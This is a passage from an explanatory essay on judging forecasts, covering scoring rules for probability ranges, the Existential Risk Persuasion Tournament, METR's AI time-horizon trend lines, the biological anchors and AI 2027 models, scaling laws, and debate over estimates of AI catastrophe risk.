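A short argument, simpler than their proof, shows why a range is never the only best report. Any report has two possible penalties, one if there is a flood and one if there isn't. As a single probability rises from 0% to 100%, the first penalty falls and the second rises, and plotting one against the other gives an unbroken curve. The point for a range can't lie below this curve, because some forecaster with a precise belief would then expect a lower penalty from reporting the range. If the point lies on the curve, the range scores the same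 as some single number. If it lies above the curve, some single number does better in one case and no worse in the other.

The argument assumes that the score is one number, that it changes smoothly with the forecast, and that it depends only on the forecast and the outcome. Dropping any one of these assumptions can avoid the argument's conclusion, but has drawbacks.

The philosopher Jim Joyce has argued that beliefs are rational because of how close they come to the truth, and also that a good state of belief can be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he cannot hold both views. The accuracy view of forecasting has a similar problem. Its supporters can either reject ranges of probabilities or accept them and look for another way to judge them.

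A rough check of probability ranges is still possible. If a forecaster gives "2% to 20%" to 200 separate events and 90 of them happen, her ranges were wrong. A range of "0% to 100%" always passes this test, however, so the test can catch overconfidence but doesn't reward informative ranges.

### Recent ways around the result

*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) has since shown a way to learn a forecaster's set of probabilities with an ordinary scoring rule, by looking at all the single forecasts she would be willing to give. The result depends on how she makes decisions when she has several probabilities in mind. Suppose hers are 2%, 8% and 20%, from the three flood studies.

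- She may accept any forecast that has the best expected score under at least one of her probabilities. She then accepts 2%, 8% and 20% and nothing else, which is exactly her set.
- She may reject a forecast only if some rival is better under all of her probabilities. She then accepts everything from 2% to 20%.
- She may want the best worst case. Under the Brier score she then gives a single number, 20%, because it is the closest to 50%.

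The third approach hides the forecaster's uncertainty, and the number she reports can also depend on the scoring rule. A forecaster whose range is 40% to 70% would report 50% under the Brier score and about 58% under another proper rule that Schervish and colleagues construct.

One reason for wanting the exact set of probabilities, and not just its lowest and highest values, is that averaging experts' views can make unrelated events look related. Suppose two experts agree that events A and B are unrelated. One gives A a 40% chance and B a 20% chance, while the other gives A 60% and B 80%. Averaging their views gives A a 50% chance overall but a 56% chance if B happens, although both experts think B has no bearing on A.

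This method reveals what a forecaster thinks, but each score still applies to a single forecast, so the town can't use the scores to tell whose set of probabilities was better.

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) include the person who will use the forecast. They show that the earlier impossibility result still holds if the forecaster and the user never communicate. In their scheme, the user tells the forecaster which methods she might use to turn a range into a decision, such as averaging or preparing for the worst, and the probability of each, but not which one she will use.

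A simplified version shows why the secrecy helps. The town announces that after receiving the range, it will toss a coin and use the midpoint on heads or the upper end on tails. It will then apply the Brier score to that number. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 2% to 20%, and accepts the town's methods, wants it to use 11% on heads and 20% on tails. Only the range 2% to 20% produces both. If she knew that the town would use the midpoint, she could do just as well by reporting 11%, or 5% to 17%.

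The drawback is that the score now depends on the user as well as the forecast. The forecaster also has to resolve her own uncertainty the way the user does. A town and an insurer might reasonably combine the same range differently, and then one forecaster's score from the town could not be compared with another's score from the insurer. Scoring this way is still progress for anyone who wants honest ranges, but it doesn't provide the kind of public record that made people trust superforecasters.

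### How many rare events would it take?

The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper for a single probability, however small, but differences in skill at forecasting rare events hardly affect the total score. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true chances of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true chance. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each must answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of a better score.

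These are orders of magnitude, and a footnote explains how Narayanan and Kapoor reached them. The following recalculation, which is not theirs, keeps the constants that they drop. With a normal approximation, the number of questions is

N = 1.645² × V / d²,

where *d* is F's average advantage per question and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two scores. Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, *d* is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, and *V* is 0.5, almost all of it luck. That gives about 2.1 billion questions, some twenty times their figure. Under the Brier score, *d* is about ε³/3 and *V* is 0.078, which gives 1.9 trillion and agrees with theirs.

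Much of this difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different questions. When F and G answer the same questions, they give the same forecast 99% of the time, and their luck on those forecasts cancels out. *V* then falls to about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score. The number falls again if every event in the questions has a true chance below 1%.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
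|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Same for both | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same for both, all with true chances below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is a little optimistic because only about five of the thousand events would happen, and the normal approximation is rough with so few. The true figure under the logarithmic score is probably nearer 1,400.

Larger errors are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine one forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. If the two disagreed this way about 300 unrelated events and none happened, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by about 20 to 1.

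Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable". This is a fair description of an ordinary tournament record but too strong as a general claim. A tournament could make the overestimate detectable by asking every forecaster about the same thousand unlikely events, such as particular banks failing or particular dams breaking within a year. The questions would need to be mostly independent, and a financial crisis could easily cause many of the banks to fail together.

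Their conclusion still holds for AI catastrophe itself. Nobody can assemble even 300 similar cases, let alone a thousand, and someone who is good at judging the risk to dams may not be good at judging the risk from AI. The better tournament would show whether a forecaster generally exaggerates small probabilities, which is useful, but it would not establish the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring encourages exaggeration. The logarithmic penalty is infinite for a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens, so they argue that someone with a range of estimates should report the higher end. But as they acknowledge in another footnote, a proper rule rewards her for reporting the average of her estimates. Suppose she is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. The weighted average is about 0.5%,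 thousands of times larger than the estimate she considers most likely. If her weights are right, though, 0.5% is also the right probability to give, so the rule has not made her exaggerate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts for the end of the century are hard to score because the events are rare and the outcomes are decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that ordinary tournaments suit such forecasts badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament on human extinction and other catastrophes. The tournament later became the main source of evidence on such forecasts.

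The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. Later stages brought the two together. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They had to explain their forecasts, and the organisers rewarded explanations that helped other people forecast better.

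The organisers could award prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The table shows the spread of estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
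| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median forecast is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagree widely with one another, as a quarter of them gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts.

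Even waiting until 2100 would not settle which group forecast better. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, the result will be almost no evidence for one group over the other, because the median probability of survival was 99.62% among superforecasters and 97% among experts, a ratio of only 1.03.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rests on the idea that if everyone in a group is trying hard to find the truth, a forecaster's best guess at the group's answer is their own best estimate of the truth. An organiser can work out the scores as soon as all the forecasts are in. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would use the same method to judge things that have no outcome to check, such as how insightful an explanation is or how much a policy would reduce a risk.

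Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known or measurable answers, including the effects of COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that on these questions it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. They question whether it works for AI risk, because the case for it assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no better way to guess what the others will say than seeking the truth.

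Both may fail here. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 5% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.0016 for saying 5% and none for saying 1%. When there is little evidence to study, knowing what people in her field usually say may help her more than thinking further about AI. Participants in a second tournament can also look up the medians from the first, so their estimates could move closer together without anyone learning anything about the risk.

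Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes, just as agreement among climate models that treat clouds the same way cannot reveal an error in that treatment. It can give people a reason to think carefully about questions that won't be answered soon, but a good reciprocal score is evidence of accuracy only if the group is accurate.

### What happened to the near-term questions

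By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On four of them, AI had progressed much further than most participants had expected. Three of the four were about benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was about AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to these outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

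| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. Multiplying the ratios favours them by about 65 to 1, but this greatly overstates the evidence because it treats the four results as independent, when one burst of progress in language models lies behind all of them. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier miss, in an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH.

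Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in all these cases, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

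Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

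### Does short-run skill carry over?

The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to decide whose views about 2100 to trust, but the early results were little help. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Short-run skill may still be useful over the long run. The correlation is between accuracy and opinions about 2100, and nobody knows which of those opinions are right. Thirty-eight questions also measure one person's skill imprecisely, which tends to hide any real correlation, and few of the questions concerned AI. For now, neither the worried nor the unworried can cite a better record as a reason to believe them.

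Evidence from other subjects is thin and mixed. In Tetlock's original study of experts, accuracy was close to chance for events five years away. In a 2023 paper, he and his colleagues went back to forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with the length of the forecast on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. This gives some reason to hope that skill lasts when it rests on real knowledge of the subject. But unlike AI, these subjects changed slowly, and the safest forecast was usually "no change".

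Old projections of global warming did well over several decades, though climate modellers had a physical theory of what they were forecasting. Sarma and colleagues describe extending the methods of short-run forecasting tournaments to distant questions as an open problem.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the institute will be able to compare accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

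## Forecasting AI capabilities: trend lines and causal models

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because companies release new AI systems every few months and researchers soon test them. Some forecasters extend a line through the test results, which suits the accuracy view. Others model the causes of progress, such as computing power, better algorithms and the help AI systems give AI researchers.

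### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend line comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks the 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The system usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for two hours.

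METR takes its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it mainly uses experts' estimates. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

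p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an *h* of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes, so its *β* is about 0.6. The curve then gives it a 91% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour one.

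### Where to start the trend line

The time horizons of the leading systems lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, so they double at roughly regular intervals. The estimated doubling time depends on how far back the forecaster goes, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three estimates.

The horizon would have to double about 3.8 times (log₂(167/12)) to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of full-time work.

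| Data used | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date, from early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days | February 2028 |

The last date is more than a year after the first, although all three come from the same set of measurements. The data alone don't determine which line to use. The choice involves Shmueli's trade-off between variance and bias, because a longer record reduces the influence of chance but includes years in which progress may have had different causes.

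To choose, a forecaster needs some idea of why progress sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of that power. Some evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Progress did not speed up on another test, which companies had not trained for in this way, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

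The slope of a trend line also depends on the scale of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading systems passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may make trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024 too steep. This can't fully explain the steepness, because the longest measured horizon then rose from one hour to 12 hours in about a year.

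METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Another LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, disputes that the data can settle the choice. METR also rejected a curve that eventually levels off, since growth had shown no sign of slowing. But it acknowledges that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the data could not have revealed a distant limit.

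### How reliable is the 12-hour figure?

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalised steep curves, a common precaution against overfitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this was a mistake because it made the curves too shallow and overstated the horizons of the strongest systems. Correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, which seems to have changed them little. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's later data, shows doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

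The corrected estimate of 12 hours depends on other choices. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, which also flattens the curve. When METR's analyst changed all those failures to successes, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's results had improved. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on five of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

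The analyst also tested how well different curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The most accurate curve gives every AI system the same slope and puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. A forecaster who judges models by out-of-sample accuracy should arguably start from that estimate. With a doubling time of 131 days, this would make the forecast date for reaching 167 hours about ten weeks later.

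The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Again assuming a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would reach 167 hours in 651 days from the lower figure and 191 days from the higher one. This 460-day gap is larger than the one between the three trend lines. The trend is more certain than any single point on it, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise the horizons of several systems together.

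### Biological anchors

Forecasters might be able to use a causal model to work out which trend will continue. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built an influential one to forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when someone could afford it.

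Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra estimated it from comparisons with biology. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. The nervous systems of all our ancestors might have performed 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. She placed other estimates between these figures, based on how much data a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need. She then gave each estimate, or "anchor", a weight and combined them into one probability distribution.

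For the second quantity, she multiplied three trends:

effective computation = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms.

Suppose that each of the three factors doubles every 2.5 years. Their product then doubles every ten months and takes about 28 years to grow by a factor of ten billion. If the efficiency of algorithms doubles every eight months instead, the same growth takes about 14 years. One of Cotra's inputs may have been off by roughly this much. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, but Epoch AI researchers later estimated about eight months for language models. In 2020 her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

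Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, objected in 2021 that the computation a brain uses reveals little about how much a quite different machine would need. The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, which supports his objection. Cotra's model represented plausible causes of progress and showed later researchers which trends to measure, but its most important number came mostly from people's guesses.

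### AI 2027 and the faster-than-exponential curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. This scenario describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One version of it extended METR's trend and had four main parameters:

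- the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need,
- the current doubling time,
- whether each doubling would be quicker than the last,
- how much AI systems would speed up research along the way.

The third parameter drew the most criticism. In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

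months. However large *n* is, the total never exceeds 10*T*, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. The table shows this for a first doubling of five months.

| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as "titotal" published a critique of the model. He pointed out that the starting horizon hardly matters on this accelerating curve. For example, starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter adds ten doublings. At a constant rate, they would delay the forecast by 50 months, but on the accelerating curve, going from 10 doublings to 20 adds only 11 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal saw little support for that shape in METR's data or in the modelers'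 reasoning.

Lifland agreed with several of the technical criticisms and corrected the model, which moved its dates somewhat later. He and his colleagues kept the possibility of acceleration in the model. They argued that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings of the time horizon may be easier. They also argued that an AI system that could do everything people can do would have no finite time horizon, so growth must speed up before such a system exists.

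A main author on METR's original paper considers this last argument good but not much help with dates. He notes in METR (2026) that there is little data on how growth will accelerate. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, a single parameter for this acceleration can move the arrival of an "automated coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050. This sensitivity is the strongest objection to relying on the model's dates. The AI Futures Project has given a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but not a reason to expect it by 2028 rather than 2045, which Broadbent's test would require.

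### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project released the newer model at the end of 2025, with dates for fully automated coding about three years later than the April model's. In February 2026 the authors compared *AI 2027* with what had happened so far. They judged that its numerical measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

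Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They call an AI an automated coder if a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

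A rough calculation shows the effect of these two changes. It assumes that a year is 12 of METR's working months, that the starting point is Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and that the doubling time is constant. The old values then give a date in autumn 2031, and the new ones a date in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier than the 2029 date, so acceleration must account for the remaining gap. A forecaster could in principle measure the doubling time, but the required horizon is a matter of judgement.

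In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it a huge weakness that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. Successive doublings from a gain of 0.5 give gains of 1, 2 and 4, which correspond to working 2, 3 and 5 times as fast as without AI. They estimate how often the gain doubles and extend that trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Uplift is closer to the outcome they care about, but it is harder to observe.

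In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress.

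That is a large change to base on one investigation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites economists who found that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi also shortened his timelines but still puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%.

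### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are the most accurate forecasting tool in AI, but they forecast something few people outside the field care about. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its training loss is the average logarithmic score of those predictions with the sign reversed, so lower is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this formula fitted the loss of more than 400 models:

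L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model and *D* is the number of pieces of text it learns from. The 1.69 stands for the part of the text that no model could predict.

At the time, developers were putting most of their extra computing power into larger models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. According to the formula, a smaller model trained on more text would do better with about the same computation. Hoffmann's team trained one, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text. Its predicted loss was 1.94, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

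It is harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly well, but it acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Part of the difficulty comes from how researchers score tests. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, it solves 0.1%, then 11%, then 60% of problems. The ability seems to appear suddenly, though the underlying skill improved smoothly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability arose this way. Scores that give partial credit can therefore help forecasters, but users often need the whole answer to be right,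 and when that happens depends on exactly how accuracy on each step improves.

Researchers can only partly explain why scaling laws hold. One theory relates the exponents to the complexity of the data. Another supposes that models learn many separate skills, starting with the most common, so later improvements come from rarer ones. Neither theory lets researchers predict the exponents for a new kind of training or which skills will appear at which loss. The fitted numbers are also less certain than originally reported. When Epoch AI researchers re-analysed Hoffmann's data in 2024, they estimated the unpredictable part of the loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69 and found that the original margins of error were far too narrow.

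Scaling laws are, for the most part, purely predictive models, and they show how useful such models can be. If a developer keeps the same training method, it can safely plan a very expensive training run around a scaling law. But a forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate research also needs to know how loss relates to useful work, and no one has established a law for that.

### How the forecasts have done

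Panels of experts have tended to underestimate AI progress, as the 2022 tournament showed for benchmarks. In a 2025 study with a more striking result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this after 2030, but testing suggested that an OpenAI system had already done it by April 2025, so the panel had also misjudged what AI could do at the time.

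People who extrapolate trends have also underestimated AI progress. In early 2026 a METR staff member wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* because forecasts made a month earlier already looked much too low. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar miss on tasks that AI systems must answer without writing out their reasoning. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

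Forecasters with a causal story have sometimes erred in the opposite direction. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. On this view, horizons might have reached 8 hours by August if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's measurements at the time. The causal story was not wrong about reinforcement learning, but it did not include the size of the effect. The following year, Greenblatt was too cautious. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

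*AI 2027* also forecast faster early progress than occurred. A reader noted in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the forecast's faster-than-exponential line reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. According to another comment, the forecast also required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, by the end of August.

| Forecast | Expected | Observed |
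|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: AI matches a top team of virologists | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Trend: horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes by 2028 | About 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: 80% time horizon | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 70 minutes in February 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench score | 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month |

This is a small sample, and people are more likely to write about forecasts that went badly wrong. The misses also differ in size. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026, so the *AI 2027* line was early by only a few months, while the expert panel was wrong by at least five years. None of this shows that *AI 2027* had the right explanation. It assumed rapid progress in a period when progress was rapid, and someone who had extended METR's trend since 2024 would also have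 done well.

### Tasks too long to measure

Forecasters are losing the measurements they need to check their trend lines. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. METR's set of about 230 tasks has reached that point. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A forecast of 167 hours is therefore about ten times the longest horizon these tasks can reliably measure.

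The set had few tasks even well below that limit. In 2025, when the leading systems had horizons between one and four hours, it had only 14 tasks of that length, according to *How to game the METR plot*. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the rest. When it expanded the set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for an early GPT-4 fell by 35%. The expansion alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Timing people on longer tasks also requires a lot of labour. Having three people attempt each of 100 month-long tasks would take about 25 years of full-time work.

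*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations that November, which added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that a computer can't mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI systems were weaker at work that required judgement. METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

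Companies' own records suggest an even larger gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam uses OpenAI and Google data on tasks their staff gave to AI systems to estimate the horizon at an 80% success rate. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools) and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled outsiders, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. The rest probably reflects how messy real work is.

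Naam concludes that the well-known charts are wrong about the real world. They would mislead anyone asking how much work a company can hand over to AI today. They could still be right about the rate of growth. If the gap stays fixed at 33 times, real-world work is only about five doublings behind the benchmark, or 15 months at the fastest rate in METR's January figures. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will widen, and a forecaster who extends METR's line to a working month will be forecasting a test score rather than the work AI can do.

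## Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe

Researchers can test a forecast of AI capabilities within months, but a forecast that AI will cause human extinction, or a disaster on a similar scale, is much harder to check. Officials still often hear estimates of this probability, usually called "p(doom)". Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. People who study AI disagree about whether governments should base policy on these estimates.

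### The case against using them

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should not rely on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them. But they think an official who restricts what people may do has to convince sceptics, and that a forecaster can support a probability in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory, or by personal judgement.

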